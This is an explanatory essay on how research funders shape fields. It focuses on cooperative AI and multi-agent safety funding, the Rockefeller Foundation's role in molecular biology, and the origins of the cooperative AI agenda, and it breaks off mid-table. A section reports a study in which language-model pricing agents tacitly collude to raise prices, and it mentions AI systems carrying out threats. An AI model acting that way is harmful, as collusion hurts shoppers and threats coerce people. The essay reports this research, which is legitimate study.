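# How Funders' Research Priorities Shape a Young Safety Field: Cooperative AI and Multi-Agent Safety

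## Research funders, their tools, and the field of cooperative AI

Research funders seldom run experiments themselves, but they decide which questions get money, on what terms and for how long. If one funder turns down a researcher in an established science, the researcher can usually try several others. A new field may have only one or two funders, so their priorities can affect what the whole field works on.

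Cooperative AI is a new field that studies how artificial intelligence can help people, organisations and other AI systems reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a UK charity, has supported the field since 2021 through a $15 million commitment from a single donor. Multi-agent safety, a neighbouring field, deals with harm that arises when several AI systems interact. In June 2026, five organisations jointly offered up to $10 million for research in that field. It is hard to tell how much this money has contributed to either field, since researchers might have done some of the same work without it.

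### Who pays

Private foundations spend money that a donor has given or promised. A board of trustees decides how to use it within charity law, without having to satisfy voters or shareholders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, describes a chief executive who reports to the board and ensures the charity complies with the law. Trustees still depend on whoever supplies the money, and the foundation also wanted its new chief executive to build "a diversified funding base".

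A foundation can change its terms within a year. In *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the Cooperative AI Foundation promised the top-ranked students up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. The next round, described in *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, offers no tuition or living stipends. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and some help with equipment.

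Government agencies spend public money and answer, through ministers or other officials, to a legislature. They normally work within budgets that others set in advance and must be able to defend their choices to auditors, so they tend to change direction slowly. One such funder is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that won seed grants of up to £200,000 each. However, Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, describes the institute as "operating at startup pace" while "carrying the accountabilities of government". She was welcoming a new chief executive from the institute, so she had reason to be generous.

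Companies spend their own revenue and answer to their managers and owners. They can drop a topic as soon as their plans change, unless a contract or a public promise commits them to it. Some give through a charitable arm, such as Google.org. *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026) announced $36 million from Google.org for groups that use AI on climate and health problems. Companies also give in kind, for instance by letting academics use their AI models free or cheaply.

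A single piece of research often draws on all of these. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), a study of AI systems that set prices, acknowledges research programmes at OpenAI and Google, support from Anthropic, a grant and a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, a grant from the United States-Israel Binational Science Foundation, and money from Harvard. The list does not show which funder, if any, the paper depended on.

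The joint call of June 2026 also mixes types of funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists the partners as a company laboratory (Google DeepMind), a philanthropy (Schmidt Sciences), the foundation itself, a UK government agency (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA) and Google.org. Schmidt Sciences runs the process, but the terms in the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* let each funder attach its own conditions to the awards it pays for. Schmidt Sciences funds long projects through a series of one-year gifts, each renewed if the work progresses, so it can change course mid-project.

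### How the money reaches researchers

The tools differ mainly in how much the funder settles before anyone applies.

- An open grant pays for a project on a topic that the researcher proposes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's ordinary project grants are open only within its field. In one of them the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 for work in 2024 and 2025 on how agents adapt to new teams.
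- A call for proposals is a public invitation to apply for money within a stated scope, meaning the topics and methods that the funder will accept and those it rules out. Here the funder has chosen the subject and the applicant chooses how to tackle it.
- Core support pays for a laboratory as a whole, including its staff and students, and leaves the director to choose the projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* reported a first major grant of this sort, $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, put in another $3 million.
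- Fellowships support a person, usually at the start of a career. The foundation picked its first 16 PhD fellows from 150 applications, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*.
- In a contest the funder sets a task and a way of scoring it, and anyone who enters works on that task. The foundation ran one, the Concordia Contest, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.
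- Workshops, seminars and summer schools bring people together for a few hours or days. They cost little next to a laboratory.
- A prize rewards a result after somebody has achieved it. The funder pays only for success, and the researchers carry the cost of failure.

Cheap tools, such as meetings and summer schools, may also be effective. Fish and her co-authors thank the organisers of a 2023 economics meeting for an environment that "inspired this research", a stronger acknowledgement than they give any of their grants. Such evidence is weak, though. The foundation reports that 74% of attendees of its 2024 summer school felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI, but people who apply to a summer school are already keen, and motivation in the week of the course may not last.

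### What cooperative AI and multi-agent safety are

Suppose two rival online shops each hand their pricing to an AI agent, a system that acts on its owner's behalf without asking at every step. Each owner tells its agent to earn as much as possible over the long run. Neither owner suggests working with the other shop, and the two agents cannot exchange messages. After a while, both agents set prices well above the competitive level.

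Fish and colleagues produced this outcome in a simulated market where two large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, set prices round after round. After each round, each model received both prices and the sales of its own product. The researchers told the models in lay terms to seek long-term profit, without mentioning collusion, punishing a rival or avoiding price wars. Prices soon rose well above the level economists predict for a single round of competition, where neither firm could gain by changing only its own price. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-term profit, the firms' profits came close to what a monopolist owning both would earn. When the researchers instead told the models that a lower price can bring more sales, prices settled lower, though still above the competitive level.

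To look for a cause, the researchers then reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding a price war. Prices were substantially higher than without the swap. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that their pricing results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those they began with.

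Some evidence also comes from simpler software in real markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. In markets with two stations, adoption raised margins by 28%.

The shops' situation is multi-principal. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and here there are two. A company that runs a team of agents on one project is a single principal, however many agents it uses.

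It is also a mixed-motive setting, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day when both charge a low price and $150 when both charge a high one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $180 and the other earns $60. Both shops are better off when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one, but each would earn even more by undercutting the other. If they competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did. Repetition changes this, because a shop that undercuts today can expect low prices from its rival tomorrow. Fish and her co-authors found a similar pattern. After one agent lowered its price, the other kept its own price down for several rounds, though by less as time went on.

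*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as AI research that helps humans and machines "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". It distinguishes this from alignment, the problem of matching an AI system's goals to its owner's intentions. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment "vertical" because it concerns the relationship between a person and that person's machine. They call cooperative AI mostly "horizontal" because it takes the preferences of several principals as given and studies how they can do well together. They thought AI researchers had neglected such problems in favour of games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In their rough count of citations, about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' references to multi-agent work concerned games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

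Research on multi-agent safety starts from possible harms. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes networks of agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Hammond and his co-authors sort the failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not. They leave out dangers that could arise in much the same way with only one AI system.

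The two shops show how the fields differ. Each agent did what its owner asked, so alignment succeeded. The agents also found a joint gain for their owners without communicating, so a researcher who measured only how well they cooperate would have to rate them highly. To a researcher in multi-agent safety, the same prices are clearly collusion.

Hammond and colleagues present their attention to unwanted cooperation as a departure from earlier cooperative AI agendas. The emphasis is different, but the agendas are closer than that suggests. Dafoe and his co-authors had already listed collusion as a possible downside of their programme, and three of the eight (Hughes, Larson and Leibo) later co-wrote the 2025 report with Hammond, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published. In its 2024 strategy, the foundation said it wanted to "control" cooperation between AI systems, not simply encourage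 it. Whether cooperation produces a joint gain depends largely on whose welfare is counted. A high price that benefits colluding sellers may be no gain overall once shoppers are included.

### Chronology, 2020 to 2026

- 2020: The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda by Jesse Clifton.
- 11 June 2020: Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).
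- December 2020: first Cooperative AI workshop, at NeurIPS; *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and colleagues.
- 4 May 2021: commentary in *Nature* by Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Thore Graepel and Kate Larson of the University of Waterloo; announcement of the Cooperative AI Foundation.
- 20 January 2022: first seminar in a series from the Cooperative AI Foundation, by Vincent Conitzer.
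- 2024: the foundation's PhD fellowship programme and the Concordia Contest.
- 19 February 2025: *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues.
- 11 June 2026: joint call for proposals, in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

### Where a funder can influence a field

A donor who worries about pricing agents like those of the two shops first chooses a field, funding AI research rather than, say, malaria work. Next, somebody has to turn the worry into a research agenda. Asking "When do pricing agents learn to collude?" leads to experiments, while asking "Who is liable when they do?" leads to legal research, and the donor's advisers may favour one without giving the other much thought. The call for proposals then determines what applicants may ask for. It also affects who applies, since a call written in the language of machine learning will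 attract few competition lawyers.

Some effects of funding take longer to appear. A laboratory that the donor pays for will train students who keep working on its questions after the grant ends. If the donor pays for a simulated market in which everyone can test their agents, it may become the standard method, and results from other settings will then be harder to compare and perhaps harder to publish. Some work will find no funder, such as a study that needs confidential sales records from real shops. And if the same few people advise every funder in the field, an applicant they turn down has nowhere else to go. Those advisers will also have helped shape the earlier stages, including the research agenda and the call for proposals.

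### Counterfactual impact

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so paying for a result does not show that the funder caused it. When choosing projects, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" and prioritizes improvements that would have been unlikely without its support. The 2026 call includes a similar test of whether commercial interests would solve the problem unaided.

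Suppose a foundation gives ten teams $100,000 each, and each team writes a paper on pricing agents. If six of the teams would have written the same papers with money from elsewhere, the foundation's counterfactual impact is four papers, each costing it $250,000 rather than $100,000.

Perhaps two of the remaining four teams would otherwise have written papers on some other problem in AI safety. In that case, research on pricing agents gained four papers, but AI safety as a whole gained only two. The estimate of four can also be too low, because the funders who would have backed the first six teams still have their $600,000. If they spend it on six more papers on pricing agents that would otherwise have gone unwritten, that topic gains ten papers.

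In a few cases, dates can show whether a funder's grants could have led to the research. Dafoe and his co-authors date the first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* to August 2019, well over a year before the Cooperative AI Foundation was announced, so the foundation's grants cannot have led to that paper. They may have led to the laboratory, the fellowships and the contest that came afterwards, but measuring their effect would require knowing what the same researchers would have done without the $15 million, which nobody can observe directly. The usual substitute is to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, but a field with a few dozen grants has very few such pairs.

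## How a foundation chose a field: Rockefeller and molecular biology

From 1933 to 1951, the Rockefeller Foundation funded a programme to bring the tools of physics and chemistry into biology. Molecular biology, which explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their molecules, took shape over roughly the same years. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". The foundation's own *Philanthropy as Field Builder* says more modestly that it "helped to spark" molecular biology. Historians have argued since the 1980s about how much credit the foundation deserves, and one thinks it contributed very little to the discipline that finally emerged.

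### How the job went to a physicist

Until the late 1920s, the Rockefeller charities gave universities money for buildings and endowments and let the professors decide what to study. In *The Management of Science*, the historian Robert Kohler (1976) found in the foundation's archives that one Rockefeller board granted $16 million for the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, of which only 1.6% went directly to research. The trustees feared that critics would accuse them of "dictating the course of scientific research".

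By then American universities had grown so much that donating buildings no longer gave the foundation much influence over science as a whole. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the separate charities into one foundation with a division for each broad area of knowledge. The new foundation would concentrate on university research, and each division's officers would decide what to support.

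The foundation had not yet decided what its natural sciences division would support. An earlier officer had started a programme in human biology, which covered heredity and race, but it did not survive the merger. A division of agriculture and forestry stayed in the plans almost to the end. In 1930 Max Mason, the foundation's president, persuaded the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr to run the natural sciences division. Spoehr proposed research on the basic science behind farming and forests, then resigned in August 1931. Mason looked for a replacement among physical scientists. One chemist was interested but would not give up his own research. That autumn Mason picked Warren Weaver, a former colleague from the University of Wisconsin, who took over in 1932.

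Weaver was a mathematician and a physicist of the old school who had dismissed quantum mechanics as a passing fashion. Quantum mechanics lasted, and he came to New York convinced that the long-term future of physical science lay in its application to biology. Kohler remarks that Mason and the trustees wanted to hear exactly this. The idea was appealing in the depths of the Depression, when critics blamed physics and its inventions for unemployment, some people called for a pause in scientific research, and goodwill was moving towards biology and the social sciences.

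Kohler attributes the choice of field to "historical contingency", and the sequence of events supports this. If Spoehr had stayed, the division might well have become a funder of forestry and photosynthesis research.

### What Weaver dropped, and the names he used

Weaver's first plan, in autumn 1932, covered nearly all of natural science. It included the physics and chemistry of "vital processes", the earth and atmosphere, genetics, quantitative psychology, the structure of matter, and statistics. Mason struck out psychology and the minor topics in physical science, and the trustees ended earth science in 1934. Weaver's diary also records that grants shifted away from astronomy and meteorology. The foundation was short of money because the yield on its securities had fallen from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, and share prices were too low for it to sell.

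The cuts left Weaver with the subjects he knew least. These subjects also overlapped with the work of Alan Gregg, who ran the medical division and wanted to build up psychiatry. In December 1933 the two presented the trustees with a joint programme. It covered psychiatry, the study of nerves, hormones, vitamins, sex, genetics and biochemistry, and much of it was called "psychobiology". Weaver promoted it in sweeping terms. In a February 1934 report quoted by Kohler, he asked whether a better genetics could help to "breed, in the future, superior men" and whether science could "rationalize human behavior".

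Some trustees were uneasy, and at the end of 1934 Fosdick led a review. He asked Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute, a separate medical research centre, to chair a panel of scientists on Weaver's programme. Flexner thought the programme would tempt researchers to choose subjects for the sake of a grant. He found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate the funding of biology, and he doubted that the programme was new. Fosdick shared the worry about temptation. Once a foundation announces an interest, he wrote, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for the subject. But he kept the programme and told the officers to economise.

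The spending cuts strengthened Weaver's position because officers themselves allocated most of the money that remained. The trustees abolished "fluid" grants, which universities could spend on research as they liked. They also trimmed general fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine, and told the officers to close older programmes outside the chosen fields as fast as they decently could.

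The trustees also urged Weaver to rename his part of the work from "vital processes" to "experimental biology". (The Rockefeller Archive Center's online history gives the earlier name as "vital essences".) In 1937 Fosdick, by now president, moved hormones, nutrition and sex research to Gregg's division. Weaver did not much mind, since these subjects had gone out of fashion, and he took the opportunity to push for organic chemistry. The name "molecular biology" appeared in 1938. Kohler holds that a single idea lay behind all these names. This is true in the sense that Weaver always wanted physical methods in biology, but the subjects changed a great deal. By 1938 proteins and genes had replaced glands and sex, which had been among the programme's main attractions in 1934.

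### How he found and managed grantees

Weaver had no training in any of the biological disciplines he had to judge. He read up on them and at first relied on committees of outside scientists, but as he grew more confident he began looking for researchers himself. His 1935 diary records interviews with scientists and tours of universities, and includes an itinerary for a trip around Europe from 1 to 27 May. He and his staff sought out researchers who already worked across disciplines and, as the Rockefeller Archive Center puts it, "persuaded them to tackle biological research".

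Weaver's main tool was the project grant, which paid an individual or a small group about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, for a specified piece of work. Typically a physicist or chemist joined a biologist to apply a new technique to an old biological problem. Weaver had intended to use several kinds of grant, but the financial crisis of 1933–34 forced him to suspend most of the others, and he soon came to prefer project grants. They were large enough not to look like scattered charity without seeming extravagant, and the universities covered the overheads. Weaver could also select every project and, according to Kohler, often influence its content discreetly.

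By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 7 in hormones and nutrition, and 6 in genetics. At the average rate, they would have cost about $260,000 a year. From 1929 to 1932 the foundation had spent $11.9 million on the natural sciences, roughly $3 million a year, most of it on buildings, endowments and other capital. The project grants gave its officers far more say over research for less than a tenth of that annual spending, although the foundation was still paying for fellowships and old commitments.

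Weaver thought about fields much as an investor thinks about companies. He left most of nutrition alone because government agencies and drug firms already paid for it. He kept embryology small because he did not think it was ready for physical methods. Biophysics had few university posts, no agreed set of problems and little standing, though it might seem the natural home for his ideas. In 1938 he called it "an orphan subject". The foundation was unwilling to endow the chairs, build the laboratories and train the recruits needed to develop it. Weaver recommended biophysics to a newer foundation, provided that it had faith and patience.

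Instead he concentrated on biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics, which had good laboratories, a supply of students and a record of success. Later writers credit him with founding a field, but he passed up the chance to build one from nothing.

He was bolder in his choice of people. Few of the scientists he funded under the heading of biochemistry were biochemists in the usual academic sense. Most were physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and other kinds of chemist, and the older leaders of the discipline in America got almost nothing. Kohler argues that this funding produced a new generation of biochemists in the late 1930s who were comfortable using isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and that the discipline changed direction as a result.

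### One laboratory: Linus Pauling at Caltech

Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had made his name by using X-rays to work out the structure of crystals. The foundation had given him a grant in 1930, when Mason's preference for physics still guided the division. Under Weaver, an interesting project also had to serve the programme to qualify, and research on the structure of minerals did not.

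On 23 November 1934, Warren Weaver told Linus Pauling to expect $10,000, probably for one year, to work on problems of biological significance (Weaver 1934, *Letter from Warren Weaver to Linus Pauling*). Three days later Pauling applied for $10,000 a year for three years, warning that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was a very difficult problem. By the end of December the foundation had agreed to all three years, starting in July 1935, and Caltech had promised another $5,000 a year. The foundation set the subject area, while Pauling chose a molecule within it and got better terms.

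Pauling began experiments on haemoglobin without waiting for the money, but in January 1935 he reported that he was having trouble finding pure substances to work on (Pauling, 1935, *Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver*).

The results came over the next fifteen years. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, describes how in 1936 Pauling discussed why proteins stop working when disturbed and sometimes recover. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and it loses its biological activity if the chain unfolds and regains it if the chain refolds correctly. Pauling later applied similar reasoning to antibodies. In the late 1930s, according to Oregon State University's chronology of his life, the foundation made a large further grant to Caltech for work on the border between chemistry and biology. By the end of the 1940s, according to the archival biography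 in SNAC's *Pauling, Ava Helen*, Pauling had worked out the alpha-helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins. He had also proposed that sickle-cell anaemia is a disease of a single molecule. His group had shown that patients' haemoglobin moved differently in an electric field from other people's.

There is strong evidence that Rockefeller money changed Pauling's topic. In the early 1930s he left a very successful line of research for biology, largely because he needed funding during the Depression, and his letters show which kind of work the foundation would pay for. It is harder to argue that nobody would have made his discoveries without the money. William Astbury in Leeds was also working on the structure of proteins, and in the 1940s Maurice Huggins and Hugh Taylor proposed their own helical chains. Somebody else would probably have found the alpha-helix, perhaps a few years later.

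### Instruments

The foundation also influenced biology through equipment. Olby describes Weaver's idea of molecular biology as "instrument-dominated", and the grants fit the description.

The ultracentrifuge spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink through it, and the speed at which they sink helps researchers work out how heavy they are. The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg built the machine at Uppsala in the 1920s, before Weaver had grants to give. Weaver's grant paid Svedberg to develop it for biochemistry, and Rockefeller money paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. Arne Tiselius also worked at Uppsala, one of the programme's main beneficiaries, and there he developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how fast they drift in an electric field. Pauling's group used this method on sickle-cell haemoglobin.

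In X-ray diffraction, a researcher fires X-rays at a crystal or fibre and works out the arrangement of its atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Astbury, whose work Weaver particularly liked, used it on keratin, the protein in wool and horn, and proposed a structure that explained why wool stretches and shrinks. His laboratory then took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA. Astbury noticed that the units along a nucleic acid chain were about as far apart as those along a protein chain, and speculated that this fit was the key to how genes and viruses copy themselves. He was wrong about the mechanism, although the structure of DNA did later help explain how genes are copied.

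An ultracentrifuge lasts longer than a three-year grant, so a laboratory that owns one will keep looking for problems it can solve. A shared benchmark can steer machine learning research in much the same way. Instruments like the ultracentrifuge were good at measuring the size, shape and charge of large molecules, but they were of little use to biologists who studied animal behaviour or ecology. Weaver's programme also offered those biologists little.

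### Who deserves the credit?

Kohler credits the relationship between funder and scientist. He describes Weaver as a "manager of science", a new kind of official who followed his own plan but needed the trust of both trustees and scientists. In a later book, *Partners in Science* (1991), Kohler argues that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines. Pauling's case fits this picture well, since he and Weaver both shaped the grant and neither could have dictated it.

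In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, Kay (1993) gives the sponsors a larger and more troubling role. She argues that molecular biology grew out of systematic efforts by leading scientists and their patrons to steer research "toward a shared vision of science and society". Weaver's 1934 report, with its talk of superior men and rationalised behaviour, is good evidence that such a vision existed and that the trustees heard about it, but weaker evidence about what happened in laboratories. Weaver was addressing anxious trustees, one of whom wanted to spend much of the foundation's money on the study of crime. Over the next four years he dropped sex research and hormones, the parts of the programme closest to social control, and moved towards the chemistry of proteins. The social aims help to explain why the foundation funded biology at all, but nobody in 1934 could have worked out from them that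 Pauling should study haemoglobin. A defender of Kay could reply that the search for molecular control over life was itself the social vision, but almost any experiment on a protein would fit that description.

Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation did not deserve the credit for molecular biology. García Deister (2011) summarises her argument in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. In Abir-Am's view, the foundation's policy was to transfer techniques from physics and chemistry into biology, and it funded carefully chosen scientists to do this in the hope of rapid progress. She called the process the "colonisation" of biology by physics. The foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money for biology from 1930 to 1960, but in her view this does not show that it mattered much to the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. She argued that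 the discipline depended on a new balance of power between physics and biology, to which the foundation contributed less than it seemed to. Abir-Am did accept that the foundation had sped up the turn towards molecules.

Four historians responded to Abir-Am in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. John Fuerst argued that physics had given biology techniques and had also defined which problems would count as molecular biology. Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer was central. He had described the programme elsewhere as an attempt to select problems, experimental systems and methods together, and so to change what biologists accepted as an explanation. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had succeeded. Abir-Am replied that Fuerst and Yoxen had mistaken the foundation's philosophy, which she called a slightly old-fashioned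 positivism, for the policy it carried out.

García Deister tests the argument on one of the best-known results in molecular biology, how a bacterium switches genes on and off. In the 1950s, Jacques Monod and François Jacob worked on different floors of the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Monod studied how bacteria start making an enzyme when a certain sugar is present, and Jacob studied viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria. They gradually realised that they were looking at the same phenomenon, and in 1961 they published a joint model of it. No funder had picked out this problem in advance. It was not even among the "great problems" of biology that Pauling laid out in 1945, when he asked the foundation to back a fifteen-year, $6 million plan.

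This is evidence against Fuerst and Yoxen's view that the programme had defined the problems. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the foundation had influence through instruments, because the foundation also supplied apparatus to French biologists in the mid-1950s, when Monod was setting up a new department.

Part of the dispute is about what "molecular biology" means. Olby distinguishes the broad programme of the 1930s, which included almost any study of living matter using modern physical tools, from the narrower field of the 1950s, which studied how DNA carries information and how cells use it to make proteins. Weaver clearly contributed a great deal to the broad programme. The narrower field grew mainly out of research by a group of biologists and physicists on viruses that infect bacteria, and out of the structure of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953.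 Watson belonged to the virus group, and Crick worked at a Cambridge laboratory of the Medical Research Council, a British government body.

The foundation helped this field too, but indirectly. Max Delbrück, the physicist who started the virus group, had come to the United States on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1937. The *Journal of Molecular Biology*, founded in 1959, was a commercial publisher's idea, not the foundation's, and the publisher had to talk the scientists into it.

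Abir-Am is therefore persuasive about the discipline of the 1960s, and the "almost singlehandedly" claim is untenable. But she goes too far if she means "more apparent than real" to apply to the 1930s as well. She herself describes the foundation moving techniques from physics into biology on a large scale, and Kohler's evidence from biochemistry suggests that this changed who worked in the discipline and what they could do.

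### Creating a field or backing people already on the move

Even in the 1930s, Weaver may often have paid for work that would have happened without him. Kohler says there was "nothing novel about Weaver's conception". Geneticists were already predicting a chemical account of the gene, chemists had promoted biology as a rich field throughout the 1920s, and physicists such as Niels Bohr expected quantum theory to transform biology.

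Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two possibilities.

- **What the scientists planned before they knew what the foundation wanted.** Some of this exists, and it points in different directions. Pauling changed course. Svedberg already had his ultracentrifuge, and Astbury was X-raying wool in the late 1920s, before Weaver had the job.
- **What became of the scientists whom Weaver turned down.** Kohler's history follows the winners, so it cannot show whether the others moved into molecular work anyway.
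- **What happened where the programme did not reach.** German researchers were studying the structure of cotton, silk and rubber fibres before Astbury took up proteins. At the Rockefeller Institute, Flexner let his scientists follow their own interests. Kay, in *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, lists the people he brought in, among them Wendell Stanley, who went on to crystallise a plant virus, one of the great molecular results of the period. So first-rate work of this kind did not need a plan like Weaver's. It may still have needed Rockefeller money, which paid for the institute as well.
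- **What happened to the subjects that Weaver cut.** If American earth science had suffered badly after 1934, that would suggest that the foundation's money was hard to replace. A historian would have to trace the people who lost their grants.

Weaver himself reviewed the programme in May 1936 and admitted that a considerable part of the money had only "added to the quantity of research in the chosen fields", without significantly changing its nature or quality. The admission is easy to believe because he had every reason to say the opposite. He also claimed that certain projects would not have happened without the programme, though their success was still more potential than actual. He named six scientists and one team of three as the best evidence, including Pauling and Astbury.

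## From a donor's concern to a research agenda: the origins of cooperative AI

Warren Weaver drew up his programme and then looked for scientists to carry it out, whereas in cooperative AI the researchers set out the problems first. Two groups had published long lists of them by the end of 2020, and the donor behind the field's foundation announced its funding in May 2021. The foundation built on one of these lists, although the other is closer to the donor's current stated aim.

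### The donor

The donor is a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research ("Center on" in some early announcements) and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. These dates come from *Polaris Ventures*, a user-edited entry on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

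The donor's statement for the Cooperative AI Foundation's launch in May 2021 describes a nonprofit concerned with "the quality of life of future generations" and does not mention conflict. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, lists reducing "existential risks from conflict" first among the donor's aims and gives cooperative AI as an example of how to do it. (An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future.) The other aims are to stop malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI and to improve the welfare of AI systems.

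The concern with conflict is probably older than that wording. The entry on Polaris Ventures lists game theory, decision theory, and peace and conflict studies among the fields it funded, which suggests an interest in how wars start. The donor has also supported the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Jesse Clifton wrote the agenda that deals most with conflict. Clifton now works for the donor and sits on the foundation's board. But donors can find new reasons for a grant after making it, so the 2026 description is weak evidence of what the staff had in mind in 2021.

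The donor had also just become much richer. Successive versions of an EA Forum entry put its equity at around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets it could not sell quickly. The $15 million it promised the foundation was about 4% of its equity at the end of May. It would have been a third in late 2020, when the donor could hardly have made the same offer, even with the same concern.

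### Clifton's agenda: why rational agents fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent "s-risks", futures with suffering on a cosmic scale. In a later introduction to its work on multi-agent systems, the center says that some of the largest s-risks involve agents who cause suffering on purpose. An AI system that carries out a threat would be one such agent. The center's staff thought that making powerful AI systems more cooperative was one of the most promising remedies. They added that others had come to similar research for different reasons, and cited Cooperative AI as an example.

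Clifton's agenda first appeared in parts in December 2019 as the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wanted to prevent "catastrophic failures of cooperation", including destructive conflict and coercion, between such systems or between people who use them.

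Clifton used a theory of war to turn this worry into research problems. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations: the sides may be unable to make credible promises to each other, each may hide or exaggerate its strength, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

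Clifton sets the third explanation aside, using an argument from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won, and both agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning. If they fight, the first country gets 40 on average (60% of 100, minus 20) and the second gets 20. If they draw lots with the same odds, the averages are 60 and 40. Both do better without dividing the territory.

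The other two explanations still hold, because the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the territory, and countries that conceal their strength may never agree on the odds. Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk took up both. One part is about credibility, and much of another is about bargaining when each side has private information.

Clifton then asked what AI would change. Two AI systems may be able to read each other's source code, which human negotiators cannot do. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz had shown that this can sustain cooperation even in a one-off game where each player does better by cheating. Each player sends a program to play for it, and both programs are written to cooperate if the other's code is identical and to cheat otherwise. Both then cooperate, and neither player can gain by sending a different program. Clifton asked how to construct such programs automatically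 for harder games, and how one robot could verify that the code it has read controls what the other robot does.

### Dafoe and colleagues: what cooperative agents need

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* was written by people who built learning systems, and they had a preferred method before there was a foundation to fund it. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind. Dafoe and colleagues describe themselves as especially "impressed by and immersed in" the achievements of deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They write that, for someone with this outlook, it is important to develop training environments and tasks where agents can learn to cooperate and researchers can measure how well they do.

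They sort the field's problems by four capabilities, which they illustrate with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding to recognize that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not seen the car. It needs communication to warn the drivers behind it about debris on the road. It needs commitment when another car will let it into a lane only if it promises not to stay there. The fourth capability, institutions, applies to drivers as a group, who might all gain from a well-designed congestion charge.

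Researchers had been working on most of this for decades. Since the 1990s, specialists in multi-agent systems had studied auctions, automated negotiation, social norms and trust. Sarit Kraus argued for more research on mixed motives in 1997. The first workshop, *Cooperative AI* at NeurIPS, called for papers on agent communication, trust and reputation, and markets, all established topics.

Dafoe and his co-authors did not claim to have discovered these problems. They thought that labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" did not make the purpose of the research clear. They presented the new field as a bet that researchers in scattered areas would make more progress if they shared a goal and a vocabulary.

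### The two lists compared

| Problem | Clifton, for the Center on Long-Term Risk | Dafoe and colleagues | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | When will others believe an AI system's threats and promises? Will rivals race to commit first? | How can agents bind themselves to a deal through reputation, contracts, delegation or hardware? | Research on war, in both agendas |
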